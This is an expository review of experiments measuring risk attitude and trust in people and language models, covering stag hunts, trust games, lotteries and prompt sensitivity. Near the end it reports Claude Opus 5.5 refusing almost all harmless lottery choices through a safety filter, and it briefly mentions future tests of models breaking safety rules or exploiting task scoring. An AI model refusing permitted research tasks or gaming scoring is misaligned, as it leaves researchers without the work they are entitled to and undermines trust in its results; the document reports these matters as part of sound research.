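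People could value a game below its matching lottery because they dislike games in general or because they fear that this partner will let them down. To distinguish the two, Bruttel and colleagues write the value of an action as

(π + α) u(high) + (1 − π − α) u(low) − δ,

where π is the stated probability of the higher payoff and u is the person's utility function, estimated from the known lotteries. The parameter δ is a fixed dislike of the source of uncertainty. The parameter α is optimism: the extra weight, beyond the stated belief, that the person gives to the higher payoff.

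One valuation cannot determine both parameters, so participants also valued the action they had not chosen. Consider a risk-neutral person in the stag hunt who chooses the €25/€5 action and thinks the partner will do the same with probability 0.7. The matching lottery is worth €19, and the lottery for the other action is worth €16.50. Suppose the person values the chosen action at only €18. If the reason is a general dislike of games (δ = 1), the person would also value the other action €1 below its lottery, at €15.50. If the reason is pessimism about the partner (α = −0.05), the person would value the other action at €16.75, because it pays more when the partner does not choose the €25/€5 action.

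Bruttel and colleagues excluded 102 participants from the main analysis because their valuations were inconsistent, for example putting a sure €15 above a sure €20. Among the remaining 126, valuations of the chosen action compared with the matching lottery as follows:

| Condition | Above the lottery | Equal | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown odds (€25/€5) | 49 people | 29 | 48 |
| Stag hunt | 45 | 29 | 52 |
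| Entry game | 80 | 12 | 34 |

Only the entry game differed significantly from the known lottery. The median person was slightly pessimistic in the stag hunt (α = −0.065) and clearly optimistic in the entry game (α = 0.214). The median δ did not differ significantly from zero in any condition. On this evidence, people have no general dislike of depending on another player, and their attitude toward it varies with the game.

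Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison between lotteries and games. Everyone valued the known lotteries first, then the unknown ones, then the games, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the difference. Also, α is the gap between the belief people state and the belief their valuations imply, so misreporting looks like optimism or pessimism. A person who acts on a belief of 0.8 but reports 0.7 would seem optimistic. That kind of misreporting could explain the result in the entry game but not the pessimism in the stag hunt.

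Earlier studies disagree on whether people dislike strategic uncertainty. According to Bruttel and colleagues, Greiner found a substantial aversion to it in bargaining games, while Ivanov classed 32% of participants in another game as liking it and 22% as disliking it. Nagel, Heinemann and Coricelli (2018) scanned people's brains during lotteries and coordination games and found that the network involved in lottery risk was active in both. This is compatible with people treating a partner as a kind of lottery, but it does not show that they value the two equally.

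### Minimum acceptable probabilities and betrayal

An experimenter can also fix the sure payment and ask for the odds, instead of the reverse. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) does this with a trust game, in which the first player decides whether to trust the second. If the first player doesn't, both get $10. Otherwise, the second player can split the proceeds, $15 each, or keep $22 and leave the first player with $8.

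Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players for their minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of a partner sharing equally at which they would trust. The player thus states the threshold belief directly. A selfish, risk-neutral player should answer 2/7, or about 0.29, and one with logarithmic utility should answer 0.35. The answer should not depend on how trustworthy the player thinks people are. If the experimenter lets the player trust only when the actual share of trustworthy partners reaches the stated minimum, misstating the threshold can only hurt the player.

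The comparison was a Risky Dictator game, in which chance, instead of the second person, decided between the $15/$15 and $8/$22 outcomes. The possible payoffs to both people were the same as in the original game. Because the second person still received money, the first player's concern for that person's payoff should affect the answers in both games equally.

First players demanded better odds in the trust game than in the lottery. Harvard Magazine (2006) reports a gap of 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. In *Betrayal aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues added China, Oman and Turkey and generally found the same pattern. They attribute the gap to betrayal aversion, the idea that losing money hurts more when someone chose to take it.

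Other explanations fit the same gap. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that some of it may come from a dislike of strategic uncertainty, and they cite work by Li and colleagues in which attitudes to ambiguity affected the decision to trust. The two-game comparison can't rule this out because it has no lottery with unknown odds. Players in the trust game only name a threshold, so in principle they don't need to know the odds. But the question is unusual, and a player who misread it as asking them to guess how many people are trustworthy would report a belief instead.

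An experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) challenges betrayal aversion more directly. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 54% of people in the experiment trusted a partner when the chance of success was 46%, while 29% took a gamble at the same odds. If betrayal aversion were the main difference between people and chance, fewer people should have trusted the partner than taken the gamble. However, these participants accepted or refused a bet at stated odds instead of naming the minimum odds they would accept. The direction of the effect seems to depend on how the experimenter asks, so a trust game alone is a poor guide to how people feel about relying on others.

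### Trust games with language models

Xie and colleagues gave these designs to language models from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model played 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background, and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding.

In the paired trust and Risky Dictator games, Xie and colleagues varied the probability of the good outcome and recorded how many personas chose to trust. Trust generally rose with the probability for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and text-davinci-003. GPT-4's curves were closest to people's, while smaller models such as Vicuna-13b showed no similar rise.

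A rising curve shows that a model's choices respond to the odds, so the model isn't simply making a default choice. It doesn't show whether the model treats a partner differently from chance, because any agent that prefers $15 to $8 should trust more often as the odds improve. The gap between the two curves would be evidence of that difference, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser inferred betrayal aversion from the same gap. Xie and colleagues give no figure for it.

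In the Fetchenhauer and Dunning comparison, 72% of GPT-4's personas trusted a person at stated odds of 46%, while 21% took a gamble at the same odds. Risk attitude alone can't explain this gap of 51 percentage points. Xie and colleagues attribute it to a preference for trusting people, which they describe as the only difference between the two games. But the prompts also differ in wording. A model may have learned from its training text that trust is admirable and gambling is unwise, and those associations could affect its choices even if it gave no weight to the partner.

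Another of their comparisons suggests that a trust game may hardly measure risk-taking in GPT-4. In the standard version, a player with $10 decides how much to send, the experimenter triples it, and the partner may return some. In the dictator version, the partner can't return anything. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the standard version and $6.30 in the dictator version. People in an earlier experiment sent $6.00 and $3.60, respectively. By the standards of the game, then, most of what GPT-4 sent was a gift, and only the extra 60 cents can count as a bet on the partner.

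Newer models may behave differently again. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared unspecified, selfish and unselfish personas with the detailed ones of Xie and colleagues. In its repeated trust game, only Claude without a persona opened as people do, sending over 60% of its money. The models also repaid trust considerably differently from people.

### GPT-4o-mini and the 9/1/8 stag hunt

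DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, used the 9/1/8 stag hunt to study risk-taking directly. They repeated an experiment by Charness and Jackson, replacing the human players with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Players in the original experiment played fifteen rounds, either for themselves or on behalf of a pair. In 500 sessions of self-play, the model chose Stag 61.13% of the time when playing for itself, almost exactly the human rate. When playing for a pair, it chose Stag 76.03% of the time, whereas people became more cautious and chose it about 44% of the time. DeAngelo and colleagues conclude that the model takes more risk when it is responsible for someone else.

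These percentages come from 15,000 decisions, but many of those decisions are not independent. Once two copies had made the same choice, they kept making it, and when playing for themselves they failed to match in only 4.3% of rounds. The first rounds therefore mostly determined how a session went. The significance tests treat every decision as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

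Self-play also leaves open what the model expected its copy to do. In a further test, DeAngelo and colleagues replaced the second copy with a program that chose at random. This comes close to a payoff-equivalent lottery:

| Partner | Stag, playing for itself | Stag, playing for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model | 61.13% | 76.03% |
| Random, Stag half the time | 36.4% | 38.3% |
| Random, Stag 7/8 of the time | 74.13% | 87.73% |

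At a probability of 7/8, a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent between the two actions. If the model knew it faced those odds, a steady preference for either action would therefore show its attitude to risk, and the 74.13% would suggest that it is risk-seeking.

DeAngelo and colleagues describe a prompt with the rules, a request for a decision and, after the first round, a summary of earlier decisions. They put the exact wording in an online appendix, and they do not say in the article that they told the model the odds or that its partner was a program. If the prompt contained nothing more, the model had to infer its partner's behaviour from at most fourteen rounds, so it was still playing a game against an unknown partner even though the experimenters had replaced that partner with a chance device.

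That uncertainty greatly affects the interpretation. Suppose a risk-neutral player starts by treating every probability of its partner choosing Stag as equally likely. After s Stags in n rounds, it estimates the chance of another Stag at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate exceeds 7/8 only after seven Stags in a row, and a single Hare keeps it from exceeding 7/8 for the rest of the session. Against the 7/8 partner, this player would choose Stag in fewer than a fifth of rounds, whereas GPT-4o-mini chose it in three quarters. The model may have started with a high estimate of cooperation, been risk-seeking, or followed some rule that involves neither.

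The results against the 50% partner are also hard to explain if the model knew the odds. At those odds, only an extreme taste for risk would make Stag attractive, yet the model chose it in 38.3% of rounds. The model also doesn't seem to simply copy its partner's frequencies. DeAngelo and colleagues note that 87.73% is close to 7/8, but copying would predict 50% against the 50% partner, not 38.3%.

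The test shows that the partner's behaviour matters. Payoffs and wording were the same against both programs, but Stag choices roughly doubled when the partner chose Stag more often. By the definition used here, that points to strategic cooperation if the record of play changed the model's prediction of the partner's choices. But a model that tends to continue patterns in its prompt would also choose Stag more often after a run of Stags.

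DeAngelo and colleagues then changed only the names of the actions, replacing "Stag" with "Option A" and "Hare" with "Option B". The model playing for itself chose the cooperative action in 1.07% of rounds, down from 61.13%. When playing for a pair, it did so in 3.09%.

The payoffs were identical, and an attitude to uncertain payoffs cannot depend on what the options are called. So neither the 61.13%, despite its close match to the human rate, nor the 1.07%, which looks like extreme caution, measures how much risk the model will accept. With the original names, the model may have recognised a famous game and recalled that hunting stag together is the good outcome, which could have made it more confident that its partner would choose Stag. It may also have favoured the word "Stag" itself. In self-play, both copies read the same names and then settled on a common choice, so even a modest effect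 on the first round could grow into a large one.

A lottery could help separate these explanations. The model would choose between a sure 8 and a gamble that pays 9 or 1 at stated odds, with the gamble called "Stag" in one version and "Option A" in the other. If the names change the choice in the lottery too, their effect does not depend on beliefs about a partner. If they change it only in the game, they more likely work by changing those beliefs.

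Short descriptions in the prompt had effects almost as large. DeAngelo and colleagues gave both copies the same persona and again recorded how often they chose Stag:

| Persona | Playing for itself | Playing for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.13% | 76.03% |
| Man | 78.67% | 55.56% |
| Woman | 63.33% | 17.51% |
| 75-year-old | 73.71% | 42.87% |
| Introverted | 12.91% | 4.18% |
| Extroverted | 100% | 88.11% |
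| Competitive | 17.87% | 89.31% |

The main finding, that responsibility makes the model bolder, holds without a persona and with the competitive persona. It reverses with the other five personas in the table, and a 25-year-old persona showed no significant difference. As with an instruction to be cautious, the choices alone don't show whether a persona changes the model's attitude to risk, its expectation of its partner, or only its idea of how such a character should behave.

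### The missing comparison in recent models

No study appears to give a language model from 2025 or 2026 all three conditions of the human design: a game, a lottery with known odds and a lottery with unknown odds. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses only lotteries. It estimates certainty equivalents for nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from lotteries with a 50% chance of each of two outcomes. To match a game, a researcher would also need lotteries at the odds each model expects from its partner.

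The Berlin participants may have carried something over from the lotteries to the game. A researcher can prevent this with a model by running each condition in a fresh conversation. Getting a meaningful certainty equivalent is harder with a model than with people. The Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure rewards honest answers because people keep the money, but a model that receives only points in a prompt may have no reason to state the lowest sure payment it would actually accept. The researcher could check the stated minimum by offering the model sure payments just above and just below it and seeing whether it accepts only the higher ones.

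## Measuring risk attitude in language models

To find out whether risk attitude explains an agent's cooperation, a researcher needs to measure risk attitude outside the game. Economists do this using lotteries with stated odds, where beliefs about a partner cannot affect the choice. They then convert the choices into a value of r, the curvature of the utility function.

### From choices to a value of r

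The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known instrument, a price list, in 2002. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between two lotteries. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries have a 10% chance of the higher payoff in the first row, and this chance rises by ten percentage points per row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and the riskier one after that. Someone who takes the safer lottery only in the first five rows has a coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, between about 0.15 and 0.41. The last row checks comprehension, because the choice is between a certain $3.85 and a certain $2.00.

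A certainty-equivalent task fixes the odds and varies a sure payment instead. Suppose an agent can have either a sure payment or a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. With the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r) and r below 1, the agent is indifferent at the payment CE for which

CE^(1−r) = 0.5 × 20^(1−r), so CE = 20 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)).

Solving for r gives

r = 1 − ln 2 / ln(20/CE).

| Certainty equivalent (tokens) | r |
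|---|---|
| 12 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.13 |
| 7.57 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.50 |

If r is 1 or more, the utility of getting nothing is minus infinity, so the agent prefers any sure payment, however small, to the gamble.

The bomb risk task, which Paolo Crosetto and Antonio Filippin introduced in 2013, needs only one answer. The participant decides how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box pays one unit, but one contains a bomb, and anyone who collects it gets nothing. Collecting k boxes pays k with probability (100 − k)/100. The average payoff is highest at 50 boxes, and an agent with risk aversion r does best to collect 100(1 − r)/(2 − r). Someone who collects 40 has an r of about 0.33. The task is less informative for a language model, which could answer 50 because it is half of 100, without weighing any risk.

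Researchers can also ask people or models to rate their willingness to take risks, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. A rating does not convert into r, and a language model's rating may repeat how people or AI assistants describe themselves in its training text. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* cites two studies in which models' stated preferences were only weakly related to their behavior as agents.

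### Certainty equivalents across OpenAI's models

The most detailed measurements of recent models come from the same preprint, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in November 2026. Its basic task is the 20-token gamble above. The sure payment ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and each model faces each payment 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to the share of sure choices and define the certainty equivalent as the payment at which the curve crosses 50%.

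The range of sure payments limits which values of r the task can measure. A certainty equivalent of 5 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and one of 15 corresponds to an r of −1.41. An agent with logarithmic utility would take the sure payment every time, so the researchers would learn only that its r was above 0.5.

They gave the task to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. The full-size models moved towards risk neutrality:

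| Model | Certainty equivalent | r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 | 0.07 |

The values of r come from the formula above rather than from estimates, because earlier work has not found a single stable utility function for language models.

The paper treats 9.49 as perfect neutrality, although the formula puts neutrality at 10. The gap probably arises because the sure payment changes in one-token steps. A model that always picks the higher average takes the gamble over a sure 9. At 10 the two options tie, and if the model then takes the sure payment, the fitted switch point falls halfway between 9 and 10. An agent with an r of 0.1 would make the same choices, so the task can't distinguish perfect neutrality from mild risk aversion.

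The smaller models changed less steadily. The smallest size at first became more cautious, with its certainty equivalent falling from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 at GPT-5.4 nano. The middle size rose from 7.23 to 10.02 in one generation. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

### Changes that should not matter

A preference for or against risk should stay the same when the layout of the prompt changes. For four recent models, the researchers swapped the order of the options, changed the reply format, and presented the eleven payments either together or one at a time. They also wrote 37 structural variants, which rephrase or reformat the prompt, and 31 variants that add a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a warning that a financial adviser will review the answer.

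The figures below are in tokens. The first row gives the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same prompt. The other rows give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents, excluding the most variable fifth of the structural variants and added sentences.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
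| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments together or one at a time | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four on every measure. One sentence in the preprint describes it as substantially more stable than the others, but this must be a slip, since the figures measure variation and, according to the appendix, lower values mean more stable behaviour. The instability is large enough to affect conclusions about risk attitude, since a drop of 1.459 tokens from 9.5 would raise r from 0.07 to 0.24.

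### Stakes, beneficiaries and scenarios

Under the utility function behind r, multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the risk premium if r is constant. The risk premium is the share of the average payoff that an agent gives up to avoid the gamble. The researchers tested this prediction with gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt included the average, so the models did not have to work it out.

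| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 to 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 to 1.9 |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The other four became more cautious as the stakes rose, as people playing for real money did in Holt and Laury's study. GPT-5.6's near-perfect stability in the token task therefore doesn't show that it maximises average payoffs in every setting.

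A model's measured risk attitude can depend heavily on the task. Qwen3-8B was close to risk-neutral at every stake in that experiment. In another set of dollar gambles, where the worse outcome was $0, it took every sure payment offered, even the smallest. Judged by those gambles alone, it would have seemed extremely risk-averse.

The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens, now with all nine models. Five responded:

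| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The certainty equivalents of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 whoever received the tokens. The five models whose answers did change with the recipient were all most cautious for a person, whereas GPT-4o-mini had chosen stag more often for a pair than for itself. The two results may not conflict, since choosing stag also depended on how the model predicted its partner would act. The lottery prompt also instructed models to estimate the recipient's preferences, so a lower certainty equivalent for a person may reflect an estimate that people dislike risk rather than the model's own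 risk aversion.

Thirteen short scenarios then replaced tokens with years of life, crop yields, computing power and other goods, again at even odds. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious only when managing a teachers' pension fund, while Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen scenarios.

Opus 5's largest departure came in a scenario about its own autonomy. It could accept a rule that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble between 80 and 10 that averaged 45. It chose the 14. If risk aversion explained the choice, it would imply an r of about 3 or more. But the model's stated reasons were that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight would catch its errors. An agent that doesn't want more of a good can turn down a gamble over it whatever its risk attitude,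 so this choice provides little evidence about r.

The preprint's introduction describes Claude Opus 5.5 as even more risk-averse, but the researchers did not measure this because they excluded the model for refusing so often. When it was choosing for itself, refusals reached 100%, even when the tokens had no stated use. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when the sure option came first, which suggests the refusals were a reaction to the prompt's wording. They came from a safety filter that gave no reason. A refusal is neither a sure choice nor a gamble, so it cannot be used to calculate a certainty equivalent.

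Every gamble in the preprint has even odds. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and if models do something similar, an r estimated from even-odds gambles will be misleading at other odds. This matters for the 9/1/8 stag hunt, where the choice depends on whether the partner's probability of hunting stag is above about 0.9.

### Default preferences in a single letter

The OpenAI trend suggests that newer models are close to neutral, but Buchanan and Foster (2026) found risk aversion in every model they tested when the models had to answer without reasoning first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, they asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios by replying with one letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. For the seven models with public weights, they read the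 scores that determine the probability of each reply. For the other five, they mostly inferred preferences from repeated answers.

They assume that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ the standard deviation. A positive β means risk aversion. Their estimates were positive for all twelve models and ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The model switches between them at a β of 0.0066, so on these estimates Qwen3-8B prefers the second and Ministral the first. β is not another version of r, because it comes from a different utility function and its size depends on measuring returns in percent.

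The models almost always ranked portfolios consistently, and none preferred a portfolio with a lower return and more risk. They were much worse at ignoring differences that should not have mattered. When A and B were the same portfolio, several models almost always chose the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster controlled for position by asking every question twice, swapping the labels the second time.

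They point out that choosing a letter by habit does not affect the payoff when the portfolios are identical. The habit is a bigger problem when measuring a certainty equivalent, which is the point where an agent is indifferent, because even a weak preference for the first option can decide the answer near that point. A researcher who always lists the sure payment first could mistake that preference for risk aversion.

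To test their method, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and then measured it on new menus. Their estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall slightly outside the intervals calculated from their standard errors. The estimates are still close enough to show that the method can recover a known preference in this kind of task, and that training can give a model a chosen preference.

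### Stated odds and records of outcomes

Whether a model reasons before answering may explain much of the disagreement. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared the choices of 20 models on three pairs of lotteries with those of 360 people and of a hypothetical agent that always maximises the average payoff. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain itself.

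The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff-maximising agent. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5, and order and framing affected their choices much more. Neither group behaved much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the groups.

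Their other comparison, which is more relevant to games, was between prompts that stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, and prompts that listed 20 or 100 past outcomes and left the model to infer the odds. When given a list, all the leading models moved away from maximising the average payoff, reasoning models moderately and conversational models sharply, while people moved slightly towards it.

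An agent in a repeated game usually sees a list of its partner's past moves but isn't told the odds of the next one. A conversational model's risk parameter r, when estimated from lotteries with stated odds, may therefore be a poor guide to how it plays. A lottery that shows past draws in the same format as the game's history would be closer to the game, but the researcher would then have to find out what odds the model inferred from those draws.

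Ge and colleagues chose lotteries in which people tend not to pick the option with the highest average payoff, which makes the gap between people and reasoning models look larger than it might be across ordinary choices. Three pairs of lotteries are also too few to show how risk attitude changes with the odds.

### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

A cautious answer can come from something other than risk aversion. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average prize, since a prize of 2^n dollars has a probability of 1/2^n. The average is therefore infinite, yet people will pay only a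 small amount to play.

Most models also made modest bids. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave a finite answer, and the median bid was $10. If that bid is a certainty equivalent, it implies an r of about 0.22 under the standard utility function. Logarithmic utility would imply a bid of $4.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers the average prize to $21. They classed 26 of the 28 models as bidding that average, which would mean an r of zero. No value of r fits both bids. No agent that prefers more money to less should bid more for the shorter game, because the original pays at least as much however the coin lands. From the reported figures, at least eleven models bid more for the shorter game.

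The likely explanation is that a model can calculate the shorter game's finite average and report it. The original game has no finite average, so the model gives a number that looks reasonable for a puzzle that may have appeared in its training data. A similar pattern appeared when models had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. About half bid $100 per game, the most they could afford.

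Telling the models to imagine being human changed some bids but left 73 of 112 response patterns in the same category. Huang and colleagues used earlier research to decide which patterns were human-like and did not run the variants with people, so the human-like labels are less certain than the contradiction between the two bids. They also asked for only a number and switched off extended reasoning in most models. A model that could reason through both games might calculate that the first is worth more.

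### Risk attitude or calculation habit

A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff is risk-neutral by definition, whatever its reason. It may be indifferent to risk, or it may just have a habit of multiplying payoffs by probabilities. Both lead to the same choices when the odds and payoffs are clearly stated. When the calculation is harder or the numbers are missing, a model that is indifferent to risk should stay risk-neutral, while one with only the habit may choose in some other way.

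*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offers some evidence that risk aversion in language models is a habit. Earlier OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure payments together, or explained their reasoning first, than when they saw one payment at a time and had to answer without explaining. Both conditions make averages easier to compare. The risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster found with one-letter answers fits the same explanation, as do the bids in the St. Petersburg game.

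Better arithmetic only partly explains why newer models choose the option with the higher average more often. The Rethink Priorities researchers had other language models classify the reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average. Most older models had calculated the average correctly but let details of the scenario outweigh it. Newer models more often ignored those details. Among replies that chose the higher average, 35% of GPT-4o's and 93% of GPT-5.6's never engaged with the scenario. Newer models thus acted more readily on a calculation that most older models could already do. This evidence is only suggestive because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its choice.

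When a model calculates which option to take, its choice also depends on which outcome it evaluates. In the pension scenario, Opus 5 received the same offer on separate runs: a sure 5% a year for ten years, or an even chance of 12% or 2%. In one reply it chose the sure return and argued that this was right for an investor with a risk aversion of about 5. In another it chose the gamble and argued that this was right even at a risk aversion of 10. Both calculations are correct, but the first evaluates wealth after ten years and the second evaluates the return in a single year. Fitting one r to both choices would therefore combine answers to two different questions.

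Models can also make stable choices without maximising the average. In scenarios where a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank, models were reliably cautious, and rewording the prompt barely affected their choices. Their choices were less stable when the prompt left it unclear whether a low number did any harm. The researchers suggest that a model is stable whenever the prompt points to one rule, either to maximise the average or never to risk falling below the threshold.

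In a game, the prompt rarely states how likely the partner is to cooperate, so a model has to estimate that probability before it can calculate its average payoff. Two models that are equally risk-neutral in lotteries may therefore play differently if one makes this estimate and the other follows a rule such as choosing the option with the best worst case. In the 9/1/8 stag hunt, that rule always leads to Hare, which would look like risk aversion even though the model showed none in the lotteries. A researcher could detect the use of such a rule by stating the probability in some versions of the game and omitting it in others.

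### Payoffs that nobody pays

Economists pay people according to their choices because people tend to be more cautious with real money than with imaginary money. The language models in these experiments receive no such payment.

The Rethink Priorities researchers tried describing a use for the tokens. More tokens would mean more computing power for the model or for another AI, or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or $10 each for a human user. The researchers did not try to convince the models that anyone would deliver these rewards. Of 42 valid comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure payment. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51 tokens with computing power at stake and by 1.06 with steering. GPT-5.6 did not respond to the descriptions at all.

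These shifts show only that the description affects the choice, although they resemble human caution with real money. A model might become more careful because the prompt resembles texts in which people are careful, even if it doesn't want the reward. GPT-5.6's indifference also doesn't show that it would ignore real consequences, since it may treat all such prompts as arithmetic.

A measured r can be useful even if we don't know what, if anything, the model wants, but it has to describe how the model chooses under the same instructions as in the game. If the game prompt tells the agent to maximise its own score, the lottery prompt should too. The researchers found that adding such a goal caused most of the instability in some scenarios. The lottery and the game should also match in payoffs, odds, unit, reply format and amount of reasoning, and the options should appear in both orders.

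A match of this kind helps predict behaviour on another short task. It is less clear that it helps predict the behaviour of an agent that works for hours with tools, where no one lists the payoffs and the agent may not recognise a decision as a gamble. The Rethink Priorities researchers leave open whether their risk profiles predict behaviour such as breaking safety rules or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and plan to test this next.

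## Predicting play from risk attitude and beliefs

An agent's risk attitude and its belief about its partner together predict what it will choose in a game. A researcher who measures the two separately can check the prediction against actual play:

1. Estimate r from lotteries that resemble the game in payoffs, wording and reply format.
2. Ask the agent how likely its partner is to cooperate.
3. Calculate the threshold belief for that r. In a stag hunt, predict Stag if the stated belief is above the threshold and Hare if it is below.
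4. Have the agent play many times and compare its choices with the prediction.

The researcher should also work out what a risk-neutral agent with the same belief would do. If the two predictions agree, the agent's play can't show whether its risk attitude mattered.

Take GPT-4.1, whose choices in the 20-token gamble implied an r of 0.29. With that r, the threshold belief in the 9/1/8 stag hunt is

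p = (8^0.71 − 1)/(9^0.71 − 1) = 3.377/3.759 = 0.898,

compared with 0.875 for a risk-neutral agent. The predictions differ only for beliefs between those two numbers:

| Stated belief | Prediction at r = 0 | Prediction at r = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Hare | Hare |
| 0.88 | Stag | Hare |
| 0.90 | Stag | Stag |

The band is only 2.3 percentage points wide. A model that states its beliefs in multiples of five percent will never give one that falls inside it, so the 9/1/8 game is a poor place to look for an effect of mild risk aversion. Other games leave more room:

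| Game | Threshold at r = 0 | Threshold at r = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, Hare worth 8 | 0.875 | 0.898 |
| Stag hunt, Hare worth 4 | 0.375 | 0.446 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (5/3/1/0, continuation 0.75, totals treated as certain) | 0.200 | 0.253 |
| Chicken (5 or 3 against 10 or 2) | 0.167 | 0.215 |

The band between the two thresholds is widest, at about 7 points, when Stag pays 9 or 1 and Hare pays roughly 4. A researcher could therefore ask for the agent's belief first, then choose a payoff for Hare that puts that belief inside the band. The new payoff also changes the partner's incentives, so the researcher would then need to ask for the agent's belief again.

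Sometimes both predictions fail. Suppose an agent states a belief of 0.7 and hunts stag in every run of the 9/1/8 game. A taste for risk would explain this only if r were about −2, and a taste that strong would have shown up in its lottery choices. A risk-neutral agent would hunt stag at that belief if it weighted its partner's payoff slightly more than a quarter as much as its own. The agent might also be following a default, or it might not have based its choice on the belief it stated.

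### Problems with asking for a belief

Asking an agent for its beliefs can change how it plays. A model might choose Stag because it recognises the game or is biased towards the word. If it first has to state a probability and gives 0.7, it may then calculate that Stag is worth 6.6 on average, and choose Hare. The researcher would then be studying a more calculating player than the one that acts when nobody asks. This is hard to avoid with people, but with a model the researcher can put the belief question in a separate conversation and compare three versions of the task: the choice alone, the belief before the choice, and the belief after it. If the share of Stag choices is the same in the first two, the question probably didn't affect the choice.

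A stated belief may also differ from the one that guides the choice. An agent that has just chosen Stag may report a high probability because that makes the choice look sensible, so its beliefs and choices would agree even if beliefs had no influence. Asking in a separate conversation avoids this, but the model may produce a number only because someone asked for one, and its play might involve no probability at all. Similarly, in the Berlin entry game, the values that human participants put on their actions implied more optimism than their stated beliefs.

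A three-point error in a stated belief is enough to spoil the test, because it is larger than the range of beliefs in which an r of 0.29 matters in the 9/1/8 game.

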